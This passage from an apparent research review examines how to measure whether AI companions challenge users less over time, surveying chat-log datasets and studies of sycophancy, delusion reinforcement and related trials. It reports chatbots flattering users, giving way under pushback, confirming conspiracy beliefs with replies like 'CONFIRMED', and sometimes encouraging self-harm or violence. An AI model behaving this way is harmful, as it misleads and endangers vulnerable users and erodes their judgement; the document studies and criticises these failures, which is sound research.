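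*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, and that reusing measured error rates for a different model assumes the judge is equally accurate on both. In an extreme case described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge caught only about a fifth of the problems in conversations with automated transaction agents. It reported no problems in one set of logs, but a count of zero from such a weak judge doesn't put an upper limit on the true rate.

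Judge errors distort the trend less when the researcher looks only at opportunities to challenge, where challenges are more common. With the same judge, a true fall from 40% to 20% of opportunities would appear as a fall from 35% to 20%. The opportunity labels need checking too, since they also contain errors.

### Comparing people with themselves

Average challenge can fall among an app's users even if no companion changes. Imagine 100 new users, half of whom have bots that challenge them at 30% of opportunities, while the other half have bots that do so at 10%. The average is 20%. Six months later, 10 people with the more critical bots remain, along with 40 who have the gentler ones. The average is now

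(10 × 30% + 40 × 10%) ÷ 50 = 14%.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found a similar effect in real logs, but from people joining rather than leaving. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, an AI assistant, for up to six months in 2024. Individuals changed their habits very little, while changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The study measured users' behavior, such as the complexity of their messages, not whether the chatbot disagreed with them.

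The remedy is to compare each person's later conversations with their own earlier ones. A researcher could fit this equation to all the opportunities in a log:

log odds of a challenge = *a*<sub>person</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × turn + *b*<sub>2</sub> × stored history + *b*<sub>3</sub> × weeks of use + controls.

Each person has their own *a*, so the difference between critical and gentle bots no longer affects the trend. Each coefficient measures how challenge changes as one quantity grows and the others stay fixed. Suppose *b*<sub>1</sub> is −0.01, and a companion challenges its user at 40% of opportunities at the start of a conversation. Fifty turns later, the log odds of a challenge are 0.5 lower, and the rate has fallen to 29%.

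The three quantities often grow together but can change separately. The turn number resets to 1 whenever the user starts a new conversation. The amount of stored history depends on how much the user talks and on what the app keeps, while weeks of use increase even if the user says little. Researchers often can't observe stored history directly, because message logs may not include the memory profile that the app added to the context. They may have to estimate the amount of stored history from the number of earlier messages.

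Comparing each user's later chats with their earlier ones doesn't remove every effect of users leaving. If users quit when their companion becomes more critical, the companions that remain in the data will be those that stayed the same or became less critical. Researchers should check whether challenge was rising in the weeks before users left.

Neighbouring turns also tend to be alike, since a companion that objects at turn 30 may object again at turn 31 about the same quarrel. Two hundred turns of one conversation therefore contain less information than 200 unrelated exchanges. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, gives a formula for the effective number of observations:

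*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* × (1 − *ρ*<sub>x</sub>*ρ*<sub>y</sub>) / (1 + *ρ*<sub>x</sub>*ρ*<sub>y</sub>),

where *ρ*<sub>x</sub> and *ρ*<sub>y</sub> measure how strongly each of the two series being compared correlates with its own previous value. Turn number rises steadily, so its *ρ* is close to 1. If the challenge labels had a *ρ* of 0.35, the median for one of the labels in Schessl's data, 200 turns would be worth about 96 independent ones.

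Schessl used 202 conversations from four people to test whether measures of a conversation were associated with labels such as manipulative replies. Of 65 associations that looked significant when every turn was treated as independent, 30 (46%) were no longer significant after allowing for the dependence between turns. One measure, a running total over the conversation, had a correlation of 0.186 with manipulative replies across the pooled turns but only 0.024 within conversations, so nearly all of the pooled correlation reflected differences between conversations.

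A study can estimate the uncertainty in its result by randomly resampling whole conversations thousands of times and measuring how much the result varies. If it aims to generalise to other users, it should resample users instead, keeping each person's conversations together. This works poorly for Schessl's data, which come from only four users, one of whom supplied 79%.

### Updates, topics, endings and role-play

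A log may not record when the company revised the model's instructions or replaced the model. Moore and colleagues could not determine which model nine of their 19 participants had used.

If each new model were more agreeable than the last, long-term users would hear fewer objections over the years for that reason alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for this trend by sending 60 fixed opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning, and the researchers measured the share of arguments in the model's first reply that supported that leaning. Among models released since 2024, this share fell by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.766).

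That trend is across release dates, so it doesn't show whether a given model changes between turn 1 and turn 80. The same study reports no trend over the course of its experiment, but that result is about how much AI chats influenced people's choices across ten separate tasks. An update could still cause a change in a particular log even when the industry average is flat. The user's app may have switched to a less critical model, or the company may have altered a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

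In chat logs, the effects of a new model can look like a deepening relationship. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, most noticeably after the release of GPT-4o. Anyone reading a single user's log might have attributed the rise to growing trust.

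To tell whether a drop in challenge comes from an update or from the length of the relationship, a researcher can compare new and long-standing users on the same dates. If challenge drops on the same day for users in their first week and users in their sixth month, an update is the likely cause. If it declines only as each user's relationship gets longer, regardless of when they started, an update is a poor explanation.

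Changes of topic can also affect the measured trend. A companion might object readily to a risky investment but seldom to a user's account of a quarrel. If the user moves from money to friendships, challenge per opportunity will fall even though the companion treats each topic as it always did. Researchers can control for topic, but a long relationship may reduce challenge partly because the user confides more, and the control would remove that effect. It is best to report the trend both with and without it.

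What a chatbot says can affect how long a conversation lasts. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, but they leave open whether romance prolonged the conversations or grew out of long ones. If objections drive people away, the conversations that reach turn 80 will be those in which the companion objected little, so challenge will seem to fall with turn number.

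Comparing early and late turns within each conversation can make challenge seem to rise when it hasn't. If a user logs off as soon as the companion objects, every objection will come at the end of a conversation.

Role-play makes both codes harder to apply. A user whose character plots to poison a king has not given the companion a reason to object, and a rival character's insults are not challenges to the user. Moore and colleagues revised their LLM judge's instructions many times to help it distinguish role-play from sincere statements. If users and companions role-play longer stories as the months pass, a judge that codes fiction as sincere will produce a false trend. Researchers can label role-play and analyse it separately, but some users will voice real worries through a character.

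### Replaying a logged conversation

Replay tests can separate some of these causes because the researcher chooses the model and how much of the chat history to give it. Three comparisons would address much of the problem.

| What the researcher compares | What stays the same | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|---|
| A late message with its full history and with no history | Message and model | The history |
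| A late message with its full history, answered by an old and a new model | Message and history | The model update |
| Early and late messages, all sent without history | Model and lack of history | What the user writes |

These comparisons don't depend on whether the real user would have stayed to read the new reply, but replay can't show how the conversation would have continued.

The old model may also no longer be available. Conlon and Schwardmann had to switch judges partway through their comparison because Anthropic had withdrawn the version of Claude they were using.

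### Which logs exist

The large public collections contain few long relationships. The original *WildChat* (2024) has about a million conversations between ChatGPT models and people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access. These conversations average 2.52 turns, and only 41% have more than one. Conversations in a later version, WildChat-4.8M, average 1.7 turns. Karnam and colleagues calculate that nearly 95% of its users appear in only one conversation, and only 837 have at least 100 conversations spread over 90 days or more.

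Even those figures are uncertain, because the dataset identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. A household might share one address, and one person might use several. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat overrepresents expert users and contains many templated requests that look automated. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also not confide much.

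*PIPPA* (2023) is closer to companionship because it consists of chats with Character.AI characters. It reports that the median conversation has 10 turns, but the longest has 11,491. Its age and role-play limit what it can show about current companions.

Donated chat histories cover much longer periods. European data-protection law lets people request the data a company holds about them, and Karnam and colleagues asked 300 ChatGPT users to request theirs and share the chats. The resulting dataset has 825,672 turns, with an average of 714 days between a person's first and last activity. It records when each message was sent and which model replied, so a researcher could compare the same person's chats before and after a model update.

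But participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so nobody who gave up on ChatGPT after a month could take part. Moore and colleagues' donors are even less representative, since they came forward because a chatbot had harmed them. Their logs can show how a companion behaved in harmful cases, but not how often such cases occur.

Companies hold the most data. Anthropic sampled 4.5 million Claude conversations from two weeks in April 2025. In the categories it analysed, such as companionship and counselling, the sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user on average. Such a sample is good for estimating the level of challenge across many people, but it can't be used to measure how that level changes for one person. Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data contain every conversation the included users had during the study period, so a company can assemble long histories.

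### Ten people and their companion

The dataset that best matches the question comes from a dedicated companion app. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released ten people's conversations with an AI friend that has its own name, mood and memory. The dataset contains 27,218 messages and covers 36 to 120 days per person. Behnam and colleagues built it to test how well AI systems remember and understand people, so they did not label challenge. But it includes both sides of each relationship from the first message to the last, so other researchers could add labels for challenge.

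Two people supplied 73% of the messages, and the lightest user's log has only 115 messages. If one user message in ten were an opportunity for challenge, the two heaviest users would have about 900 opportunities between them, while each of the five lightest would have roughly 5 to 20. A researcher could probably detect a large fall in how often the companion challenges the user, say from 40% to 20% of opportunities, in each of the two heaviest users' logs. Clear falls in both would show that challenge can decline in a real companion relationship. If the rate held steady in both, that would count against the idea that a decline is inevitable. Neither result would show what happens to most users, even of the same app.

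The dataset would be less useful for finding the cause of a drop in challenge. To protect privacy, Behnam and colleagues shifted each person's dates by a different amount, between 60 and 359 days. The gaps between each person's messages are still exact, so a researcher can measure weeks of use. But without the real dates, and with no model version among the listed message fields, a researcher couldn't match a sudden drop to an update or check whether it happened to all ten people on the same day.

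A language model also rewrote every message to hide who wrote it. Behnam and colleagues intended the rewriting to preserve what people said, but they did not measure how it affected the scores of systems' replies. If it turned "I really don't think you should" into "maybe think about it", a researcher using the log would undercount the companion's objections. The researcher could still detect a trend if the rewriting softened early and late objections equally, but only someone with the original text could check whether it did.

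The companion spoke first on about half of the active days, so it partly chose the topics. This affects the count of opportunities to challenge the user.

Replaying the logged messages to a model would avoid some of these problems. Behnam and colleagues had a model answer 1,533 of the users' messages with five different selections of earlier text, ranging from none to the ten preceding messages. They scored the replies against a reference answer, but other researchers could repeat the test with full histories and count how often the model challenges the user. However, this would test whichever model the researchers chose rather than the companion these people had been talking to.

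### Privacy

Long personal conversations are difficult to publish because they reveal so much about people. Microsoft can't release the Copilot logs, and Karnam and colleagues will delete theirs within three years of finishing the project, so outsiders can't check either team's labels against the original text. The ten people in RealCompanion agreed to the release. A committee at the company operating the data approved it, but no independent ethics board reviewed it. RealCompanion's terms of use forbid claims that the relationships helped or harmed anyone. Logs also describe people who never consented, such as users' friends.

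A company could apply a published coding scheme to its own logs and, instead of the conversations, release counts of opportunities and challenges by week of use and model version, grouped so that no user can be singled out. Hicke and Tomlinson did something similar with the Copilot data, reporting only totals and averages over more than 200 users, and they published their code and their labels for WildChat. Independent raters would still need supervised access to a sample of the conversations to tell how many real challenges the company's judge had missed.

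## What analyses of real chat logs have found

Researchers have labelled millions of real chatbot conversations, but none of the main published analyses compares how often a chatbot challenges its users at turn 5 and turn 80, or in the first month and the sixth. Most report only an overall level for the behaviour they measure. The trends they report are in other things, such as the user's mood or how common distorted beliefs are from month to month. Where the logs identify the chatbot, it is a general assistant, mainly Claude or ChatGPT, rather than a dedicated companion app.

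### How often Claude resisted its users in 2025

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), an early baseline, identified 131,484 conversations out of about 4.5 million (2.9%) in which people wanted relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and Anthropic left roleplay out of the rest of the analysis because it was so rare.

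Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety or to comply with Anthropic's policies. In coaching, it often resisted requests for dangerous weight-loss advice. In counselling, it pushed back when people said they intended to harm themselves, or when they asked for a diagnosis or professional therapy, which Claude can't provide.

This kind of resistance only partly overlaps with challenge. Declining to diagnose someone counts as resistance, even though Claude hasn't disagreed with anything the person believes. Many opportunities for challenge also contain no request to resist. If a user writes that Mia must hate her, for example, a judge looking for resistance could easily miss a reply that asks what Mia actually said. The count does include some disagreement, since Anthropic gives challenging negative self-talk as an example. But most of the reported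 reasons concern safety, so the figure probably measures refusals better than everyday objections.

The study also didn't count opportunities for challenge, so it can't show whether a rate just under 10% is too low.

The only trend the study reports is in the user's mood. For conversations with at least six user messages, Anthropic had a model rate the tone of the first three and last three from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The average rose slightly, and the most common result was no change. Anthropic suggests this means Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. But a user may well cheer up on hearing that Mia is a terrible friend, so a better mood doesn't rule out sycophancy. Anthropic also notes that people may describe a problem in their early messages and discuss it more neutrally later.

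Anthropic looked separately at conversations with 50 or more user messages, in which people worked through trauma and conflicts at work, discussed AI consciousness and collaborated on creative projects. In longer conversations, counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude resisted users in these conversations, so the study can't show whether Claude objected less in them.

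*The Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*. This, too, is an overall rate and doesn't show whether ChatGPT's behaviour changed as conversations went on. It is also a rough measure of sycophancy because it depends on how replies begin. "Yes, you can freeze cooked rice" isn't sycophantic, and a serious objection might begin with "I can see why you'd think that". The conversations may not be typical, because they came from links that users had created to share their chats, as beSpacific reports.

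### Sycophancy in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy directly. It took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In 37,657 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, for example whether to take a job.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each conversation on whether Claude was willing to push back, maintained its position when the user objected, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

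| Guidance conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| About spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of these sycophantic conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

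Anthropic offers user pushback as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Judging by the published averages, this difference probably explains very little of the 16-point gap in sycophancy between relationships and guidance overall. If pushback raises the chance of sycophancy by 9 percentage points, then 6 points more pushback would add only about half a point to the rate. Pushback could matter more if its effect is much stronger in conversations about relationships than elsewhere. Otherwise, the main cause is probably something about the subject itself, such as hearing one side of a quarrel.

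The difference between 18% and 9% may also overstate the effect of pushback. One of the judge's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position under pushback, which Claude can fail only if the user pushes back. Conversations with pushback are probably also longer, which gives Claude more chances to write a sycophantic reply. Even so, the result is consistent with the scripted tests, in which models often gave in to a user who kept objecting.

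These figures don't show whether sycophancy changes over time, because Anthropic rated each conversation once, as a whole, and included only one conversation per user. Sycophancy might rise over a relationship if users push back more as they get to know a chatbot, but the study did not test this.

Comparing the 9% with the earlier figure of under 10% also doesn't show how Claude changed between 2025 and 2026. The earlier figure counts resistance and the 9% counts sycophancy, and a conversation can easily contain neither.

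### Retraining Claude to hold its position

Anthropic used what it had learned about pushback to train two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified typical ways users pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create fictional relationship scenarios. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

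Anthropic tested its new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of a conversation, presented the earlier replies as the model's own, and had it write the next one. This replay test is especially difficult because a model that stays consistent with earlier replies will tend to continue being sycophantic.

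On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved across all personal guidance, although the invented scenarios used in training covered only relationships. Anthropic warns that it can't say how much of the improvement came from those scenarios, because many things change between models. To find out, it would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the scenarios and one without.

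The choice of conversations may also favour the new models. If Opus 4.6 had failed in some of them, it would be tested partly on conversations chosen because of its own failures. And since Anthropic chose only conversations that had gone wrong, the results don't estimate how often the new models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

One example suggests how a longer conversation can help a model challenge its user. A user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

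### Distorted beliefs, attachment and vulnerability

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. They also rated conditions that might make such harm more likely, including how vulnerable the user was and how attached they were to the AI. After a first model filtered out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on scales from none to severe.

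| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | Claude leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | Claude validates a questionable belief or fails to challenge a misperception | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Attachment | The user enjoys the routine but has an independent sense of self-worth | The AI takes the place of human relationships | The user's identity is bound up with the AI |
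| Vulnerability | The user is under some stress but coping | The user is in acute distress or going through a major upheaval | The user is in crisis or may be in immediate danger |

The first scale is more relevant than Anthropic's 2025 measure to whether Claude challenges users, because failing to object can be enough for a mild or moderate rating. But the scale also covers active validation and invented facts, so it can't show how often Claude failed to challenge users.

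About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The ratings are approximate. Over 95% were within one step of a human's rating, but one step on the four-step scale can be the difference between moderate and severe.

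Some of these people used Claude as a companion. Among the more attached users, Claude's most common roles were substitute therapist and romantic partner. Some users gave it a name and an anniversary, and kept "memory files" to carry the relationship from one conversation to the next.

Potential for harm was generally more common at higher levels of attachment and vulnerability. If users become more attached over the months, potentially harmful conversations might also become more frequent. But this comparison is between different conversations, and the pattern could appear even if the chatbot never changed how it treated users. People who arrive in distress might become attached quickly and also ask for more validation.

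To examine how conversations developed, Sharma and colleagues also grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs into 132 clusters, and had Claude Opus 4.5 classify a summary of each cluster. In most of these conversations the distortion escalated, for example by spreading to more beliefs. Claude usually contributed through sycophantic validation. In one cluster, people who suspected that others were watching them described increasingly elaborate conspiracies over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users rarely tested their beliefs against reality. By contrast, when people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude, most conversations stayed at about the same level.

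This is the study's closest evidence of a trend within conversations, but it concerns users' false beliefs growing, not Claude challenging them less. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user can become surer of a false belief while the chatbot's rate of disagreement stays low and constant. The study's researchers also selected these conversations because they contained serious distortion, so a high share would be expected to escalate. Many other conversations may have begun with a similar suspicion and ended after Claude questioned it.

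### Why the monthly figures rose

Sharma and colleagues also examined a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Attachment, vulnerability and related conditions also became more common. These are changes across the whole sample over time, so they don't show that Claude challenges people less as a relationship develops.

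The horizontal axis of these curves is the calendar month, so the point for October 2025 combines people who had just started using Claude with people who had used it for a year. The researchers did not link conversations from the same user, so they couldn't separate the two groups. The overall curve could rise even if Claude's treatment of each user never changed.

Sharma and colleagues considered several explanations:

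- People may have brought more personal problems to Claude. They did, but the rates also rose within the high-risk subjects, so this can't be the whole explanation.
- Different people may have been giving feedback. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, for instance, there would have been fewer complaints about them, and a larger share of the ratings would have come from personal conversations.
- New models may have behaved differently. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, whereas a change caused only by a new model should have been more sudden.
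- People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude as they used it more.

Only the last of these involves the length of the relationship, and even then the change would begin with the user.

User ratings help explain why sycophancy is hard to train away. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements and showed signs of harm, often including regret. A company that trained directly on these ratings would therefore reward some conversations in which Claude should have objected.

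Anthropic's own preference model, which scores replies during training, did not show the same strong preference. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share of harmful ones, so this preference model would not have made the problem much worse or corrected it.

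### Nineteen people who came to harm

Moore and colleagues studied far fewer people than the Claude studies did, but had much more of each person's chat history. They analyzed 19 people's chat logs, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067, and one person's log covered 1,006 days. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages for which the logs recorded the model. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had discovered a way to travel faster than light.

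The researchers used an LLM judge to apply 28 codes to the messages, and its coding agreed only moderately with people's. The paper's introduction puts sycophancy at more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, but the caption to the chart it cites gives more than 70%.

Both totals cover more than sycophancy in the usual sense. One code, for summarising what the user has said, applied to 36% of chatbot messages. Another, for positive affirmation, applied to 65% and includes emotional validation and reassurance, even when they contain no praise. A message such as "That hurts, especially at such short notice" could therefore count, although it endorses nothing false.

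The more specific codes are less reliable. The judge marked 37.5% of chatbot messages as giving the user or their ideas grand significance, but in the validation sample, most human raters agreed with the label for only 4 of the 13 messages marked this way. The judge applied the code for dismissing counterevidence, the one most relevant to challenge, to about 3% of messages. That code's accuracy is unknown because the 20 messages used to check it included none that most raters considered an example.

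The study does measure challenge in two kinds of crisis. Moore and colleagues confirmed by hand that 69 user messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and that 82 expressed violent thoughts about others. They then checked whether the chatbot objected within the next three messages.

| User's message | Chatbot discouraged harm | Chatbot encouraged or facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 56.4% | 9.9% |
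| Violent thoughts about others | 16.7% | 33.3% or 17% |

The paper's figure for encouraging violence is a third in the introduction and a chart, but 17% in the main text. The lower figure may be an error, because it almost matches the 16.7% for discouraging violence. Both figures are uncertain, since human raters agreed with the judge on only 3 of the 10 messages it had marked as facilitating violence. Whichever is right, the chatbots seldom tried to talk these users out of violence, even when the need was obvious.

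These figures average early and late messages together, so they don't show change over time. Comparing early with late messages would have been weak evidence anyway, because there were so few cases, mostly from a handful of people. There is far more data on delusions, which users endorsed in 27,677 messages. Nearly all of those messages gave the chatbot an opportunity to challenge the user, but the coding scheme didn't record whether it disputed the delusion. Adding a code for this would let researchers use these logs to test directly whether challenge declines.

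### Romance, sentience and long conversations

The link between romantic messages and longer conversations is the one result from these logs that involves length. Moore and colleagues estimated it, and similar links for their other codes, with the equation

log(messages remaining) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> × (code present) + *β*<sub>2</sub> × (fraction of the conversation completed) + *ε*.

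Here "code present" is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if it doesn't, and *ε* is the error term. *e* to the power *β*<sub>1</sub> is the ratio of the remaining conversation length with the code to the remaining length without it. For romantic interest from either side, this ratio was more than 2. The chatbot's claims to be sentient also predicted longer conversations.

The equation compares messages at the same relative position in a conversation, such as a tenth of the way through. At that point, a conversation of 100 messages has 90 left and one of 1,000 has 900. Because the number of messages left is a fixed share of the total, the result mainly shows that romantic messages tend to occur in conversations about twice as long. It doesn't show whether romantic messages make conversations longer or longer conversations lead to romantic messages.

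The equation doesn't measure disagreement, so it can't show whether the chatbot challenged its user less as the conversation went on. A companion can be affectionate and still challenge someone. For example, it can say "I love you" and, in the same message, urge them not to stop taking their medication.

### How one delusional reply leads to another

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, some of the same researchers (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same 19 people's logs message by message. They wanted to test whether user and chatbot draw each other into a delusion, as Dohnány and colleagues had proposed. An LLM judge marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs.

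In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades as the conversation continues. For the chatbot's replies, the model has the form

log odds of a delusional reply = *α* + *β*<sub>C</sub>*z*<sub>C</sub> + *β*<sub>U</sub>*z*<sub>U</sub>,

where *z*<sub>C</sub> is the accumulated, fading influence of the chatbot's own earlier delusional replies, and *z*<sub>U</sub> is that of the user's delusional messages. A matching equation covers the user's messages. Together they give four paths of influence.

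| Path of influence | Time for the influence to halve | Average increase in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones | 2.5 replies | 1.09 |
| User's earlier messages on their later ones | 2.4 messages | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 messages | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 replies | 0.24 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's own earlier replies had the largest influence overall because their effect lasted long enough to accumulate. In a rough calculation using the average estimates, each delusional reply adds one unit to *z*<sub>C</sub>, which then shrinks by about a quarter with every further reply. Ignoring the user's influence, the chance that the next reply is delusional is about 7% after no delusional replies, 17% after one, 42% after three in a row and 77% after ten.

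This fits the idea that chatbots stay consistent with what they have already written, but the data can't rule out a simpler explanation. If someone talks about telepathy for an hour, the chatbot may keep endorsing it because the subject hasn't changed, rather than because of its own earlier replies. Some of that persistence would still be included in the statistical estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that patterns over time can't prove cause, and that they could not ethically run an experiment that draws people into delusions. Replaying the logs with neutral replies in place of the chatbot's earlier ones would be a safer way to distinguish the two explanations.

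The model also fits the data better when it includes the chatbot's influence on the user. This suggests that the chatbots did more than echo beliefs that would have developed the same way without them, though the same caution about cause applies.

The estimates suggest that a delusional exchange might be easier to interrupt than its length implies. In the model, the influence of any one reply falls to about 7% of its original strength after ten more replies. If a chatbot stopped endorsing the delusion, most of the influence of its own past replies would therefore soon fade, even after hundreds of messages. But Mehta and colleagues modelled only endorsements, not refusals or corrections, so they can't say whether challenging the delusion would make that influence fade faster. They cite clinical work suggesting that flatly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

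## Trials and surveys that follow users for weeks or months

A chatbot that takes the user's side can change how that person behaves after a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Fortune, 2026), so they were general assistants rather than companion apps. When people had not sided with the user, the models still did about half the time (Mountain View Voice, 2026).

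One user asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the user's good intentions and blamed the park. Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports that sycophantic replies reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict by up to 28%, and that people preferred the affirming model.

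These experiments show how too little challenge affects people. Trials that last for weeks can also show whether people tire of constant agreement or come to rely on it. But even the longer trials can't show that chatbots challenge people less over time, because the researchers decided how sycophantic each chatbot would be.

### Three weeks of agreement, neutrality or challenge

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants in total. In the longest study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot.

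All three bots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic bot supported the user's views, and the challenging bot pointed out flaws and contradictions in them. The neutral bot offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tends towards sycophancy, the researchers used a model to remove any remaining validation from the neutral bot's replies.

Participants had 12 conversations over three weeks, each lasting 7 to 20 turns, on personal topics they chose from a list. The researchers wrote the topics so that the user would be doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Nearly every conversation therefore gave the AI an opportunity to challenge the user, which is probably not true of most chats with a companion.

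The table compares the sycophantic bot with the neutral one. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by a measure of how much people's scores vary. When *d* is 0.2, a random person from the group with the higher average will outscore a random person from the other group about 56% of the time.

| Outcome | Result with the sycophantic bot | Size of effect (*d*) |
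|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from close friends and family over the AI | 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| How much better people understood the user than the AI did, in the user's view | 0.13 points, against 0.56 with the neutral bot | 0.25 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 |
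| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |

The clear effects are small. Satisfaction with social contact was also an exploratory measure, so that result is less certain than the main outcomes. Participants enjoyed their time with friends somewhat less, though they didn't see them less. The statistical analysis suggests this was because participants compared the AI with people. The closer the AI came to making them feel as understood as people did, the less satisfied they were with people.

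Friends can also raise the objections that a sycophantic bot leaves out, but only if the user talks to them. In another of the five studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the bots and then imagined raising it with someone they trusted. Those who had used the sycophantic bot expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26).

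Ibrahim and colleagues did not find all the effects that the *Science* paper might lead one to expect. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic bot didn't make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral bot did. The two papers measured different things, but the result may also reflect the comparison with a neutral bot, which doesn't object to users either. If the harm comes mainly from a missing objection rather than from praise, both bots would cause it, and a companion that never took sides would be little better than one that flattered users.

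### How the participants' questions changed

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of the three-week trial, which contain 95,405 messages from 1,015 people. They counted how often users treated the chatbot as an "oracle" by asking it for an interpretation, a judgement, a decision or the wording of a message. "Should I end this friendship?" would count, for example, but "What should I think about before I talk to her?" would not.

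Users asked oracle questions in 5.4% of their messages to the sycophantic bot, 5.5% to the challenging bot and 4.4% to the neutral bot. So people seem to ask a chatbot for verdicts more often when it has opinions, whether or not it agrees with them.

The trial gives no good evidence that sycophancy made oracle questions, which ask the bot for a verdict, increase faster. They became significantly more common over the three weeks with the sycophantic bot but not with the other two. However, the other groups' rates also tended to rise, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the three trends (*p* = 0.990).

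Users may have asked the two bots different kinds of questions. Those with the sycophantic bot increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others, while those with the challenging bot increasingly asked it to judge whether something was right.

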